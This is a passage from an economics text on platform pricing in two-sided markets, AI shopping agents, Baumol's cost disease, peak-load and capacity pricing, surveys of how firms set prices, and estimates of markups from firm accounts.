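Rochet and Tirole (2003), in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, worked out how a platform should divide its charges between two groups. In their basic model, a payment card company charges the buyer pB and the seller pS for each transaction, which costs c to process. A card payment happens only if the buyer and seller both want it, so the number of transactions is proportional to the share of buyers willing to pay pB multiplied by the share of sellers willing to pay pS.

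If the platform raises the buyers' price by a small amount d, it collects d more on each remaining transaction. It also loses a fraction ηB·d/pB of its transactions, where ηB is the elasticity of buyers' demand. Each lost transaction costs it the whole margin, pB + pS − c, including what the seller would have paid. At the best price the gain and the loss are equal, so pB + pS − c = pB/ηB. The same argument applies to sellers, which gives

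pB + pS − c = pB/ηB = pS/ηS

For example, suppose buyers value paying by card at 0 to 40 cents per payment and shops value it at 0 to 60 cents, with values spread evenly across each range. Processing a payment costs the platform 10 cents. The platform earns the most by charging buyers 10 cents and shops 30 cents. Three quarters of buyers and half of shops accept these prices, so 375 of every 1,000 possible payments take place and the platform earns $112.50. If it charged each side 20 cents, the total price would be the same, but only 333 payments would take place and it would earn $100.

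Rochet and Tirole (2005), in *Two-Sided Markets*, define a market as two-sided if the way a platform splits the price between its two groups of users matters as well as the total. With payment cards, the split would not matter if shops added their fee to the bills of customers who pay by card. Card companies often forbid this, and Rochet and Tirole note that British shops seldom did it even when allowed.

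In the example, the elasticity is 1 for shops and one third for buyers, so the group with the higher elasticity pays more. This is the reverse of the Ramsey rule for a firm with several separate products. A card payment needs both a buyer and a seller, so the platform loses the same margin if either drops out. It therefore sets the two prices so that raising either by one cent would lose the same share of transactions.

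The platform may also charge one group more because of who is in the other. American Express could charge shops high fees because they particularly wanted its corporate cardholders. American debit card networks charged shops little because shoppers already had bank cards that would work, while shops had to buy machines for entering PINs. Console makers sold consoles cheaply and made money from game developers, whereas Microsoft made money from Windows users and spent heavily on supporting developers.

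### When a free user is profitable

In Rochet and Tirole's basic model, the cost belongs to the transaction, so there is no separate cost of serving a buyer. Many platforms instead pay to serve each user and charge people for joining. Armstrong, in *Competition in Two-Sided Markets* (2006), gave a pricing rule for a platform of this kind that has no rivals:

p₁ = c₁ − b₂n₂ + n₁/s₁

Suppose a platform serves users (group 1) and advertisers (group 2). Serving one more user costs c₁. Each of the n₂ advertisers gains b₂ from that user, so the platform can charge each of them b₂ more without losing any. To attract the user, it has to lower the price for its n₁ existing users. If a $1 cut attracts s₁ users, attracting one takes a cut of $1/s₁, which loses n₁/s₁ in revenue from existing users. At the most profitable price, the new user's payment plus the extra advertising revenue equals the cost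 of service plus this lost revenue. The price is therefore c₁ − b₂n₂ + n₁/s₁, which is the cost of serving the user, minus the benefit to advertisers, plus a market-power term.

If a user costs $2 to serve, and each of 1,000 advertisers would pay half a cent more to reach that user, the user brings in $5 of advertising. The net cost of serving the user is then −$3. If the market-power term is $3, the best price is zero, and the platform makes $3 on each user. Because the free service is profitable, it is neither charity nor predatory pricing, in which a firm accepts losses to drive out rivals and then raises its price. If the user cost $8 to serve, a free service would lose $3 per user and would need another explanation.

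A platform can have market power even if it charges users nothing. Here the net cost of a user is -$3, the $2 cost of service minus $5 in advertising revenue, so a price of zero is $3 above net cost. Under perfect competition, users would get that $3 in cash or better service. If the market-power term were $4, the price would be $1, still below the cost of service. Similarly, a platform may charge advertisers far more than it costs to show an advertisement and still make no profit, because it may spend all $5 on attracting the user.

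Schmalensee (2014) makes the same point in *An Instant Classic* with the example of a shopping mall that offers free parking. A nearby car park might complain of predatory pricing, but the mall earns its money from the shops. One can't infer that the mall lacks market power from its free parking, or that it has a lot from the fact that its shops pay higher rents than shops downtown, where parking is scarce.

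Ordinary price theory still applies to platforms. If p is the total price and η is the sum of the two elasticities, Rochet and Tirole's conditions give (p − c)/p = 1/η, which is the Lerner rule. The card company's total price is 40 cents and its cost is 10 cents, so its margin is three quarters of the price. Armstrong's rule is also the Lerner rule, with the benefit to the other group subtracted from cost. A sawmill makes a similar calculation when it subtracts its sawdust revenue from the cost of its planks.

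The usual logic still applies, but using it takes more information. A sawmill can look up the price of sawdust, but the platform's $5 depends on how many advertisers it has, and therefore on what it charges them. An economist has to work out both prices together. Schmalensee warns that standard tools for analysing mergers become complicated and need much more data when they account for the links between groups.

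Platform prices also differ from razor-and-blade prices in how well they serve the public. Someone buying a razor takes the price of blades into account, as Rochet and Tirole observe, but someone joining a platform has no reason to consider the benefit to advertisers. Weyl (2009), in *A Price Theory of Multi-Sided Platforms*, showed that a profit-seeking platform considers that benefit only in part, because it values each advertiser's benefit at what a marginal advertiser, one almost indifferent about joining, would receive. If a new user is worth half a cent to a marginal advertiser and a full cent to the average one, a platform with 1,000 advertisers acts as if that user brought $5 of benefit rather than $10. It therefore has too little reason to attract users, even when it serves them for free.

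### When several platforms survive

Schmalensee points out that most platforms are not monopolies, despite their network effects. One reason is that further growth in a network eventually adds little value for its users. Peitz and Sato (2025), in *Asymmetric Platform Oligopoly*, quote the example of somebody searching eBay for a vintage Rolex, who benefits greatly from the first few listings but does not need a thousand. Another reason is that some people prefer a smaller network, such as a dating site that limits choice, because each person there faces fewer competitors.

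Peitz and Sato model platforms of unequal quality in a market where each user joins only one. A platform that everybody expects to be empty stays empty, as in Katz and Shapiro's model. But if every platform starts with at least a few users and network effects are not too strong, people's later choices lead to an outcome in which all the platforms survive, though the better ones are larger. The difference between price and marginal cost for one group is then

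p − c = (1 − α − β·m/n)/(1 − n)

where n is the platform's share of that group and m is its share of the other. The strength of the network effect within the group is α, and β measures how much the group's presence benefits the other group. With two equal platforms and no network effects, the margin is 2 in the model's units. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, the margin is 1. Each user now helps to attract others, so platforms compete harder for every user. The same network effects that can hand a market to one firm therefore lower prices when several firms share it.

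When members of one group multihome, prices can also fall for the other group. In Rochet and Tirole's model of two competing platforms, the sellers' elasticity ηS becomes ηS/σ, where σ is the share of a platform's buyers whose business a seller would lose by leaving that platform. If 60 of every 100 customers who pay with one card would use another when a shop stopped accepting it, σ is 0.4 and the elasticity is two and a half times as high. Rochet and Tirole note that the difference between American Express's fees to shops and those of Visa and MasterCard shrank in the 1990s, as more American Express customers got a second card. They describe such cases as casual evidence that still needs statistical testing.

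A market is most likely to tip when the products are similar but incompatible, people use only one, and the network is worth much more than the product itself. Even in such a market, an additional platform isn't always good for everyone, since Peitz and Sato found that a new platform's entry can leave one of the two groups worse off.

### AI agents as buyers

In the textbook model, buyers know every price. AI agents, programs that can search, negotiate and pay on a person's behalf, could bring real markets closer to this. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) discuss this idea in the theoretical essay *The Coasean Singularity?* The title refers to Coase's argument that the costs of finding prices, bargaining and enforcing contracts shape how people organise firms and markets.

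An AI agent can read every review and compare thousands of offers. It may be less susceptible to advertising than a person, and it can start haggling over a holiday rental more than a year ahead. Shahidi and colleagues think agents have the best chance of lowering prices where firms profit from customers' mistakes. For example, many people choose mobile phone contracts that don't suit how they use their phones, and an agent could choose a better one.

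Price differences between shops have largely persisted despite the internet, which many economists expected to end them. Sellers found ways to make their offers harder to compare. Better search can even raise prices when products differ.

Imagine two shops, each selling a jacket that costs $40 to supply. Ann values one at $100 and the other at $60, and Ben's values are reversed. If they can't tell beforehand which jacket will suit them, each expects either jacket to be worth $80, and competition pushes both prices down to $40. If agents can tell them which jacket will suit them, each shop can charge $100. To win the other shop's customer, it would have to cut its price to just under $60, and it earns more by selling one jacket at $100 than two at that lower price. Ann and Ben both get the right jacket, but their expected surplus falls from $40 each to zero.

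Much also depends on who supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring themselves from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors. A shopping site's own agent can use the site's data and may work better there, but it may steer people towards products that earn the site more and may not search other sites. An independent agent can compare sites only if they let it in. Some platforms have tried to keep AI agents out with lawsuits, technical rules and stricter terms of service.

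The supplier of an independent agent could become a gatekeeper too, because it would stand between shoppers and sellers much as a card company does. If the agent uses $2 of computing to arrange a purchase and sellers will pay $5 for the referral, the supplier can again charge shoppers nothing under Armstrong's rule. It would then earn its money from the sellers that the agent is supposed to compare.

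Agents make it easy to use many shops, which weakens each shop's hold on its customers. But if each shopper relies on one agent that has learned their tastes, shops have to deal with every agent to reach every shopper. Shops could then compete more on price while the suppliers of agents take much of the gain. Suppliers would find this harder if people could move their preferences and purchase history to another agent in a few minutes, or ran two agents and compared the answers.

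## Theory of services that depend on labour or limited capacity

A barber can cut only one person's hair at a time, and a hotel can let each room to only one party a night, so neither can keep adding customers at almost no cost, as a software firm can. Another haircut or hour of legal advice takes somebody's labour, whereas another hotel room, seat on a flight or hour on a server uses capacity that the owner has already paid for. Letting an empty room therefore costs little more than cleaning it afterwards.

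Labour can also stand idle, so the division is not sharp. Fuchs (1968), in *Productivity in Services*, estimated that a fully occupied American barber in 1959 would have given three haircuts an hour at about $1.50 each and earned about $4 an hour after the shop's share. Barbers averaged $1.68 an hour, so they apparently spent more than half their time waiting for customers. A waiting barber who gives one more haircut uses only time that would otherwise have been idle.

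### Why one unit may not replace another

Vargo and Lusch's *The Four Service Marketing Myths* examines the features that marketing scholars use to distinguish services from goods. Scholars usually say that sellers cannot store services, customers consume them as they are produced, and their quality varies. Each feature weakens the assumption that one unit is as good as another.

A factory can make chairs in a quiet month and sell them in a busy one, but a hotel cannot save Tuesday's empty room for Saturday, because it sells the use of the room on a particular night. When output cannot be stored, units are interchangeable only if they are available at the same time. *Le coût de l'électricité au Québec* applies this to electricity, treating a kilowatt-hour from a winter evening as a different good from one produced after midnight.

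Customers also help produce many services. A lawyer needs the client's documents and an honest account of what happened, so the same hour of work may achieve much more for one client than for another. *Consumer Participation and Productivity in Service Operations* describes the customer as an untapped productive resource. Fuchs points out that supermarket shoppers fetch their goods and carry them home themselves, which small grocers used to do for them.

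Hill (1977) argued in *On Goods and Services* that services are not a special kind of good, because people cannot exchange them as they exchange goods. A customer cannot resell a haircut, for example, so a barber can give students a discount without the risk of resale. But if a factory sold chairs to students at half price, some students would buy extra chairs and resell them, which would push the student price and the full price together.

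When quality varies, buyers are less willing to switch to the cheapest seller, because a cheap lawyer may be a bad one. Output is also hard to count. Lawyers often charge by the hour, but time worked is a poor measure of what the advice was worth. Hill warned that prices cannot exist without units of quantity, a problem that also troubles official statisticians.

Vargo and Lusch argue that none of these features distinguishes services from goods. Goods can perish, the benefits of a service can last for years, and manufactured goods varied widely before mass production. They are right that the list doesn't define a service, but for pricing it is enough to know whether a seller can store unsold output and sell it later.

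### Baumol's cost disease

When labour is the main cost of a service, its price depends on wages, which depend partly on what workers could earn elsewhere. Baumol (1967) argued in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* that this makes some services steadily more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Someone who buys an air conditioner doesn't care how much labour went into it, so the manufacturer can keep reducing the labour. In teaching or live music, the labour is much of what people pay for. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour in total, and the audience would object to attempts to reduce it.

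Suppose an economy has 100 workers, who make chairs or cut hair, and wages are the only cost. A barber gives two haircuts an hour. A factory worker makes two chairs an hour at first, but this output then doubles three times. The factory can double wages each time without raising the price of a chair. The barber shops have to match those wages or lose their barbers.

| Chairs per worker per hour | Hourly wage | Cost of a chair | Cost of a haircut | Workers cutting hair | Haircuts per hour |
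|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $20 | $10 | $10 | 50 | 100 |
| 4 | $40 | $10 | $20 | 67 | 133 |
| 8 | $80 | $10 | $40 | 80 | 160 |
| 16 | $160 | $10 | $80 | 89 | 178 |

In Baumol's notation, a worker provides *a* units of the service or *b*eʳᵗ units of the manufactured good, where r is the growth rate of factory productivity and t is time. The service therefore costs (*b*/*a*)eʳᵗ times as much as the good. The wage cancels out of this ratio, so the result doesn't depend on how fast wages rise, provided they rise together in both sectors. If wages had stayed at $20, a haircut would still cost $10 at the end and a chair $1.25.

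The last two columns show what happens if people always buy equal numbers of chairs and haircuts. More and more workers then have to become barbers, so growth slows. If factory productivity grows by 2 percent a year, total output grows by 1 percent a year at first and by about 0.2 percent when the economy reaches the bottom row.

People might instead spend a fixed share of their income on each product. Half the workers would then remain barbers and still give 100 haircuts an hour, while the output of chairs rose from 100 to 800. Baumol wrote that services with fairly elastic demand tend to decline and might eventually vanish. In this example only the ratio of haircuts to chairs approaches zero, but the number of haircuts would also fall if demand were more elastic. Baumol thought something similar had already happened to large private houses that need many servants.

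"Cost disease" is a slightly misleading name, because an hour's wage buys two haircuts in every row of the table. Haircuts become harder to afford only for people whose incomes grow more slowly than wages. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* discusses this problem and what could be done for poorer people when income inequality is growing.

### Services that became more productive

Baumol claimed that the technology of an activity largely determines whether its productivity grows quickly or slowly, which is more than the arithmetic requires. Hairdressing does not fit this claim well. Fuchs compared American barber shops with beauty shops, which were similarly small and used little equipment. Between 1948 and 1963, output per worker rose by 0.3 percent a year in barber shops and 1.7 percent in beauty shops. Prices rose by 4.1 percent a year in barber shops and 2.1 percent in beauty shops.

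A new chemical process had halved the labour needed for a permanent wave. Beauty shops also employed more part-time staff for busy periods, and customers bought several treatments in one visit. Barbers had lost most of their shaving business to safety and electric razors. Men could shave much faster at home than before, but the figures for barber shops did not include this gain.

Baumol also put retailing among the activities with fairly constant productivity. In the figures Fuchs used, output per worker in American retail and wholesale trade grew by 1.6 percent a year from 1929 to 1965, not far behind the 2.1 percent in manufacturing. Some of this growth may have come from shops passing work on to their customers. The economist David Schwartzman estimated that retail output grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1929 to 1963 by the usual measure, but by only 1.3 percent after allowing for reduced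 service. Fuchs thought the true rate was between these two estimates.

Baumol's conclusion about slowing growth also assumes that households buy the services, but many services are inputs for other firms, as *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* notes. Suppose a factory gets 3 percent more from its inputs each year, and a fifth of its costs go to accountancy, where productivity grows by 1 percent a year. Together, these gains raise productivity by about 3.2 percent a year. If accountancy grew to two fifths of costs, the total would be about 3.4 percent, so moving workers into the slower industry would raise growth.

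Baumol accepted that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance. A recording of the quintet costs almost nothing to copy, so listeners who are happy with it avoid the rising cost of concerts. Legal advice could change in a similar way if clients accepted answers from an AI model. Computing capacity would then limit supply more than lawyers' hours would. Baumol's theory explains what happens to costs while productivity lags, but it doesn't reliably predict which services will keep lagging.

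### Who should pay for idle capacity

Hotels, power stations and data centres need enough capacity for their busiest periods, and some of it is idle the rest of the time. In France in 2009, demand for electricity reached 92,400 megawatts for a single half-hour in February and fell to 31,526 megawatts at its lowest (Joskow and Léautier, *Optimal Wholesale Pricing and Investment in Generation*). Engineers and economists began looking for the right way to charge for such capacity in the 1890s, and the French economist Marcel Boiteux gave the formal answer, now known as peak-load pricing, in 1949.

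Suppose a company rents out servers for the day or for the night. Owning a server costs $10 per 24 hours whether or not anyone uses it, and running it costs $1 per period. At price p, customers want 210 − 10p servers by day and 60 − 10p at night, and the price in one period doesn't affect demand in the other.

The efficient prices are $11 by day and $1 at night. Customers then rent 100 servers by day and 50 at night. Half the servers are idle at night, so one more rental costs only $1, and a higher price would turn away people willing to pay that cost. By day every server is busy, so one more rental requires a new server, which costs $10 to own and $1 to run. The company's revenue and costs are both $1,150. If it had to charge the same price day and night, it would need at least $11 to cover its costs, and nobody would rent at night. Separate prices therefore benefit the night customers,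 while the day customers pay no more than they would have anyway.

This works only if the peak does not move. If night demand were 160 − 10p, a night price of $1 would attract 150 customers and the night would become the peak. *Peak-load Pricing*, a section of an open textbook, shows that both periods must then share the cost of capacity, at prices that make the two quantities equal. Here those prices are $8.50 by day and $3.50 at night, with 125 servers in use in each period. *Contributions to the theory of marginal cost pricing* says American writers pointed out that peaks can move, which British writers seem to have ignored.

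### Short-run, long-run and opportunity cost

Short-run marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit with existing capacity. Long-run marginal cost also includes the cost of adding capacity. In the original example, the short-run marginal cost at night is $1, and the long-run marginal cost of serving one more daytime customer is $11.

When all 100 servers are busy, the company can serve another customer only by turning somebody away. The opportunity cost of that server is what the person turned away would have paid, which is also $11. The two costs match because the company has the right number of servers. With any other number, the daytime price that just fills the servers differs from $11:

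| Servers owned | Daytime price | Night price | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | $13 | $1 | $160 |
| 100 | $11 | $1 | $0 |
| 120 | $9 | $1 | −$240 |

Boiteux (2015), in *La vente au coût marginal*, first published in 1956, described this as a general result. Pricing at marginal cost loses money when a firm has too much capacity and makes money when it has too little. At the right capacity, the last plant exactly pays for itself. He complained that people often confuse marginal cost with running cost, and so conclude that marginal-cost pricing can never pay for equipment.

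That conclusion is correct for the $10 million program, but the company can buy servers one at a time, so revenue from a busy period can cover the cost of the capacity it requires. Real plants often come in larger sizes, so revenue matches cost less exactly.

Boiteux also used the long-run concept to decide whether prices should reflect the costs of old or new plants. In his example, old hydroelectric plants produce power for 2 francs a unit and new ones for 3.50. A manufacturer who sees a price of 2 francs might build a factory nearby, and the utility would then have to supply it from a new plant at 3.50. Boiteux would charge everyone 3.50, since any customer who used less would save the cost of new capacity.

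Water behind a dam costs nothing to release, but Joskow and Léautier explain that it still has an opportunity cost, because the operator could save it for an hour when electricity is worth more. To work out that cost, the operator has to forecast future prices and rainfall.

Short-run and long-run marginal cost can imply quite different prices. *L'intérêt général et l'investissement* describes how engineers at the state monopoly Électricité de France (EDF) developed long-run marginal cost in 1948–49 while rebuilding its tariffs. Lepage later investigated, for the French industry ministry, a complaint that EDF was underpricing household electricity to encourage people to install electric heating. EDF replied that it had built too many nuclear plants, so marginal-cost pricing required low prices.

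EDF's reply was reasonable as a statement about short-run cost. But Boiteux had advised setting regular tariffs as if capacity always matched demand, so that customers could rely on them. Someone who buys electric heaters during a surplus, for example, will still be using them after the surplus ends.

### Airline seats and spare servers

An airline faces a harder version of the problem because it doesn't know how many people will want a particular flight. Revenue management means changing prices, and the number of seats on sale at each price, as bookings come in.

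Suppose a flight has four seats left. The airline can sell them now for $120 each or hold them for late travellers who would pay $400. It puts the chance of at least three late travellers at 40 percent and of at least four at 15 percent. Holding the fourth seat is worth 0.15 × $400, or $60, so the airline should sell it now. Holding the third is worth $160, so the airline should keep it, along with the first two, which are even more likely to sell to late travellers. Carrying one more passenger costs very little in each case, so the decision to sell one seat and hold the others depends almost entirely on opportunity cost.

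Joskow and Léautier note that airlines and hotels combine peak-load pricing with price discrimination. The two can be hard to separate, because business travellers often book late, when few seats are left. But if an airline still charges $400 on the last day for a seat on a half-empty flight, scarcity can't be the reason. The airline is probably charging more to people who have little choice about when they travel.

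Cloud computing companies such as Amazon sell spare server time at a discount, often called a spot price, on condition that they can take the server back at short notice. This keeps the opportunity cost low, because a spot customer doesn't block anyone who would pay more. Many computing jobs can also wait. A film studio can process its images overnight, for example, but if enough customers do the same, the peak moves to the night and the night price should rise above running cost. AI companies face similar opportunity costs when their chips are fully occupied.

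If prices can't rise, sellers have to ration another way. Most households pay the same price for electricity at all hours, so in a shortage the system operator may have to cut off whole districts. Joskow and Léautier imagine one customer who values electricity for heating at €200 per megawatt-hour and another who values it for lighting at €100. If the operator could cut only the lighting, the shortage would cost €100 per megawatt-hour. If it had to cut both equally, the shortage would cost €150.

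### Judging a markup at the peak

Much of the factory model still applies to these markets if economists treat output at different times as different products. Marginal cost still rises, but in an extreme way, staying at $1 per rental until the servers are full and then jumping. Entry still matters because new firms will add servers as long as the daytime price is above $11.

The Lerner index can suggest market power where there is none when capacity is limited. A daytime price of $11 and a running cost of $1 give a high index of 0.91, but the company makes no profit and would face the same price under perfect competition. The gap can be far larger in electricity. Joskow and Léautier report estimates in which competitive peak prices reach 60 times the off-peak price, because few customers respond to prices and the plants that serve the peak may cover their fixed costs in about 50 hours a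 year.

Replacing running cost with opportunity cost corrects this error but can hide real market power. A monopolist in the server market would own only 50 servers and charge $16 by day. All 50 would be busy, and the next customer would be willing to pay almost $16, so the price would again match the opportunity cost. But long-run marginal cost would still be $11, so each server would earn $5 a day more than it cost. The monopolist could keep that profit only if other firms were unable to add servers.

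## Surveys of price setting and estimates of markups

In the examples so far, every firm knew its marginal cost and demand curve and used them to work out its best price. In the 1930s, a group of Oxford economists began asking businessmen how they actually set prices. R. L. Hall and C. J. Hitch published the answers from 38 firms in *Price Theory and Business Behaviour* (1939). Kishore (2020), in *Theory of Full-Cost or Average Cost Pricing*, breaks the sample down into 33 manufacturers, three retailers and two builders. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but the answers were hard to reconcile with the theory that firms set prices from marginal cost and demand.

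### Full-cost pricing

Many of these firms followed what Hall and Hitch called full-cost pricing. The manager estimated the average cost of a unit at a normal level of output, including a share of overheads, and added a percentage for profit, without considering marginal cost or the elasticity of demand.

Full-cost pricing differs from the Lerner rule when fixed cost changes. The car company in the earlier example sells 32 cars at an average cost of $16,900, so adding about 61 percent to full cost would give the most profitable price, $27,200. If its fixed cost then rose by $1,000 and it kept the same percentage markup, it would raise the price of each car by about $50. Under the Lerner rule, the price should not change.

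Hall and Hitch thought their rule would maximise profit only by accident. They justified it by arguing that producers cannot know their demand curves. But they also explained why prices barely moved in the 1930s by supposing that a firm expects rivals to match its price cuts and ignore its price rises, so it has little to gain from either. Mongin (1997) points out in *The Marginalist Controversy* that a firm that reasons this way does know something about demand and is trying to maximise profit.

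A rule of thumb can also be right even if nobody calculated it. If the elasticity is 5 and each unit costs the same to make, a firm that always adds 25 percent to that cost is charging the most profitable price. *Procurement without Priors* (2025) gives another reason for such rules, in a model of a seller who knows nothing about what the buyer will pay. If cost rises with the square of the quantity, for example, charging double the cost guarantees the seller at least a quarter of the total gain that trade could produce, which is more than any other pricing rule guarantees.

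### Can managers' answers refute the theory?

Richard Lester, an economist at Princeton, asked similar questions about wages. A minimum wage introduced around 1940 had raised labour costs in the American South relative to the North, yet employment in some affected industries had grown more in the South. Lester (1946) asked firms how they reacted when their relative costs rose. The most common answer was to make production more efficient, followed by installing labour-saving equipment, selling harder, and changing prices or quality. Cutting output and employment, the response the competitive model predicts, came last. Lester concluded that marginal analysis as a whole was in doubt.

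Fritz Machlup replied to all three the same year. He distrusted questionnaires, partly because economists and businessmen use words differently. He compared a manager to a driver overtaking a truck, who judges speeds and distances well without being able to write down the physics. He also argued that the theory is meant to predict which way prices, output and employment will move after a change, and that it can do this even if managers don't think in its terms.

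The comparison with the driver is fair, because a manager who has never heard of elasticity may still charge less where customers are quick to leave. But the comparison also means that the theory has to be judged by what firms do. Mongin notes that some of the evidence from Lester and from Hall and Hitch concerned the kind of prediction Machlup had in mind.

The dispute faded in the early 1950s after Richard Heflebower showed that firms' margins varied with the business cycle and that actual prices departed from full-cost calculations. Most economists concluded that full-cost pricers were responding to demand after all. Mongin was unconvinced, with some reason, since the Lerner rule gives a specific margin for each elasticity of demand and Heflebower did not check, even roughly, whether firms' margins matched it.

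Firms gave similar answers in a later survey of more than 14,000 firms in seven European countries, which Altomonte, Barattieri and Basu (2015) analysed in *Average-cost pricing*. About 37 percent said that the market fixed their prices. Among those that added a margin to cost, 73 percent added it to total cost and 27 percent to variable cost. The share using total cost ranged from 62 percent in Britain to 84 percent in Spain and hardly varied with firm size. Across industries, it was lowest, at about 65 percent, in publishing, printing and recorded media, where costs look most like those of software.

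Altomonte and colleagues also found that, across 473 American manufacturing industries, output prices followed the prices of variable inputs less closely where fixed costs were likely to be important. Firms that mark up full cost would behave this way, because variable inputs make up a smaller part of the total when fixed costs are high, so the survey answers probably reflect how firms actually set prices. But the European firms also named customers' response to price changes as one of the main influences on the size of their markup. They seem to start from full cost and then adjust for demand.

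### How marginal cost behaves in practice

The factory model depends on marginal cost rising with output. Between 1990 and 1992, Blinder and a team of graduate students asked executives about this directly, in interviews at 200 randomly chosen American firms, with a response rate of 61 percent. *On Sticky Prices* (Blinder 1994) describes the survey, and *Asking About Prices* (1998), which Blinder wrote with three co-authors, gives the full results. The sample represented private, unregulated, nonfarm business, which accounted for about 85 percent of GDP. Each firm's chance of selection was proportional to its value added, so percentages of firms can be read as percentages of output.

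Firms producing only 11 percent of this output said their marginal cost rose as they produced more. Firms producing 48 percent said it was roughly constant, and those producing 41 percent said it fell.

There are good reasons to doubt the last figure. The interviewers avoided the term "marginal cost" and asked about the variable costs of producing additional units. Even so, they often had to repeat or explain the question, and ten executives couldn't answer it. Blinder suspected that some executives were describing average cost, which falls in any firm that spreads a fixed cost over more units. In *Asking About Prices*, a review of the book, Denslow was struck that 40 percent of executives said a 10 percent price cut would not raise their sales at all. He wondered what else they had misunderstood if they had misunderstood that question. Open Oregon's *Testing the Neoclassical Theory of the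 Firm*, a textbook chapter, adds that 84 percent of those who gave an answer put their elasticity below one. A firm with such a low elasticity could earn more by raising its price. Perhaps many executives assumed that their rivals would match any price cut.

Even so, one would have to discount the answers very heavily to conclude that rising marginal cost is normal, and other surveys had similar results. Open Oregon describes a 1952 survey of American manufacturers by Wilford Eiteman and Glenn Guthrie, in which average cost fell up to full capacity for 60 percent of products and was U-shaped for only 5 percent. In *Price Setting*, Bewley (2025) drew on hundreds of interviews with people who set prices and found that marginal cost in manufacturing tends to stay flat or fall until the plant reaches capacity, and then jumps, much as it does for the server company in the previous section.

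Open Oregon concludes from the cost surveys that firms can't be setting marginal revenue equal to marginal cost, because they would lose money if they did. Only price-takers would lose money this way. The car company's average cost falls at every level of output, yet it follows this rule to choose its price and makes $329,600. The surveys are evidence against the model of price-taking firms with rising costs, but they are much weaker evidence on whether firms maximise profit.

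Much of manufacturing did not fit the textbook model either. In Blinder's data, manufacturers were somewhat less likely than other firms to report rising marginal cost. Large fixed costs, flat marginal cost and prices above marginal cost are common among firms that make physical goods, so software is an extreme case of a common pattern.

In Blinder's survey, about half of output came from firms that changed their main prices once a year or less. After a change in cost or demand, a firm typically waited around three months before changing its prices. Blinder asked executives to rate twelve explanations for this delay, and they gave the highest rating to the fear of raising prices before their competitors did.

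### European and recent surveys

Fabiani, Druant and colleagues (2006), in *What Firms' Surveys Tell Us about Price-Setting Behavior in the Euro Area*, combined surveys by nine national central banks, covering more than 11,000 firms. Most firms set prices by adding a markup to cost, many charged different customers different prices, and in nearly every country the median firm changed its price once a year. Manufacturers were over-represented, but some of the surveys reported services separately. In Portugal, 63 percent of service firms reviewed their prices mainly at fixed intervals, compared with 32 percent of goods producers. In Spain the figures were 40 and 29 percent. Luxembourg had the opposite pattern, so the difference between services and goods is at most a tendency.

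More recent data also suggest that services prices move more smoothly. *Gas supply shocks, uncertainty and price setting* (2025) uses a Bank of Italy survey in which almost 90 percent of manufacturers changed their prices in 2022. Manufacturers' price increases then fell abruptly, while those of service firms stayed high for longer. One possible explanation is that service firms' costs are mostly wages, which catch up slowly with inflation, but the comparison alone can't establish this. In the New York region, price increases sped up in 2025, especially in manufacturing, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Firms’ Inflation Expectations Return to 2024 Levels* (2026). These broad comparisons group software firms with hotels and hauliers, so they provide little evidence about software.

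Economists at three Federal Reserve banks interviewed 33 American business leaders in 2021 and later surveyed about 700 firms. Liberty Street Economics' *How Businesses Set Prices* (2025) describes the interviews. Nearly every firm had a target margin, but hardly any applied it mechanically. An equipment manufacturer whose costs had risen by 4 percent raised prices by 2.5 percent because customers would remember what they had paid two years earlier. A construction company said it might raise its margin from 5 to 7 percent once it had enough work for the year. One retailer tested a 7 percent price increase in one or two stores, and shoppers bought less.

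These managers pay attention to demand. The Lerner rule would require them to use elasticities to set a markup, but even those who spoke of "elasticities" did not do so. They treated a high elasticity as a reason to hold back a price increase. Machlup would have expected roughly this, but a manager who moves prices in the right direction may still be far from the most profitable price.

### Inferring markups from accounts

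Managers can't state their markup if they don't know their marginal cost. In the 1980s, Robert Hall proposed a way to estimate markups without observing marginal cost, and Jan De Loecker and Frederic Warzynski adapted it to individual firms in 2012. *Micro and Macro Perspectives on Production-Based Markups* (Fernald, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the method and the disputes about it.

Suppose a firm has revenue of $100 and spends $50 on inputs that it can adjust freely, such as materials. Using 1 percent more of them would cost it 50 cents. If output then rises by 0.85 percent, the extra output is worth 85 cents at the current price. Goods that sell for 85 cents therefore cost 50 cents to make, and the markup is 0.85/0.50, or 1.70. In general,

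markup = output elasticity × revenue / spending on the input

where the output elasticity is the percentage rise in output from using 1 percent more of the input. The formula doesn't require any information about customers or competitors. It assumes only that the firm keeps its costs as low as it can, adjusts the input freely and takes the input's price as given. Economists can therefore apply it to thousands of firms at once, whereas estimating demand, as in the study of the car market, takes detailed data on each product.

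Now suppose that another $25 of the firm's spending, which the accounts list as overhead, also varies with output. Spending on variable inputs is then $75. If the elasticity for this larger group of inputs is 0.95, the estimated markup is 0.95 × 100/75, or 1.27, even though the firm and its prices have not changed.

Revenue and spending come from the accounts, but the elasticity has to be estimated from how firms' output varies with their inputs. Fernald and colleagues describe the resulting markup as a residual, which means that any error in the accounting figures or the elasticity shows up as market power.

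One check is to repeat the calculation with a different input. A firm has only one markup, so any freely adjustable input should give the same answer. Raval (2023) found that the average markup in American manufacturing between 1970 and 2010 rose by about 90 percent when calculated from labour but fell by about 50 percent when calculated from materials, so at least one of these estimates must be wrong. A likely reason is that machines replaced workers, which reduced wages as a share of revenue. If an economist holds the elasticity of labour fixed, the calculated markup rises when that share falls, even if the true markup hasn't changed.

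### Did American markups rise?

The best-known markup estimates are in *The Rise of Market Power* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020), which uses the accounts of listed American companies from 1955 to 2016. It treats the cost of goods sold, an accounting item that covers direct production costs, as the variable input. The average markup, weighted by sales, was fairly stable until 1980 and then rose from 1.21 to 1.61. The median firm's markup hardly changed. Most of the rise came from firms that already had high markups, which they raised further while taking a larger share of sales.

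James Traina (2018) objected that the cost of goods sold leaves out marketing, management and research, which companies report as overhead and which make up a growing share of their spending. When he included these costs in the variable input, most of the increase in markups disappeared. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger responded by adding overhead to the production function as a separate input. Their estimated markup was then lower throughout but still rose, from 0.98 in 1980 to 1.32. The 1980 figure is hard to believe, since it implies that the average dollar of sales cost slightly more than a dollar to supply at the margin.

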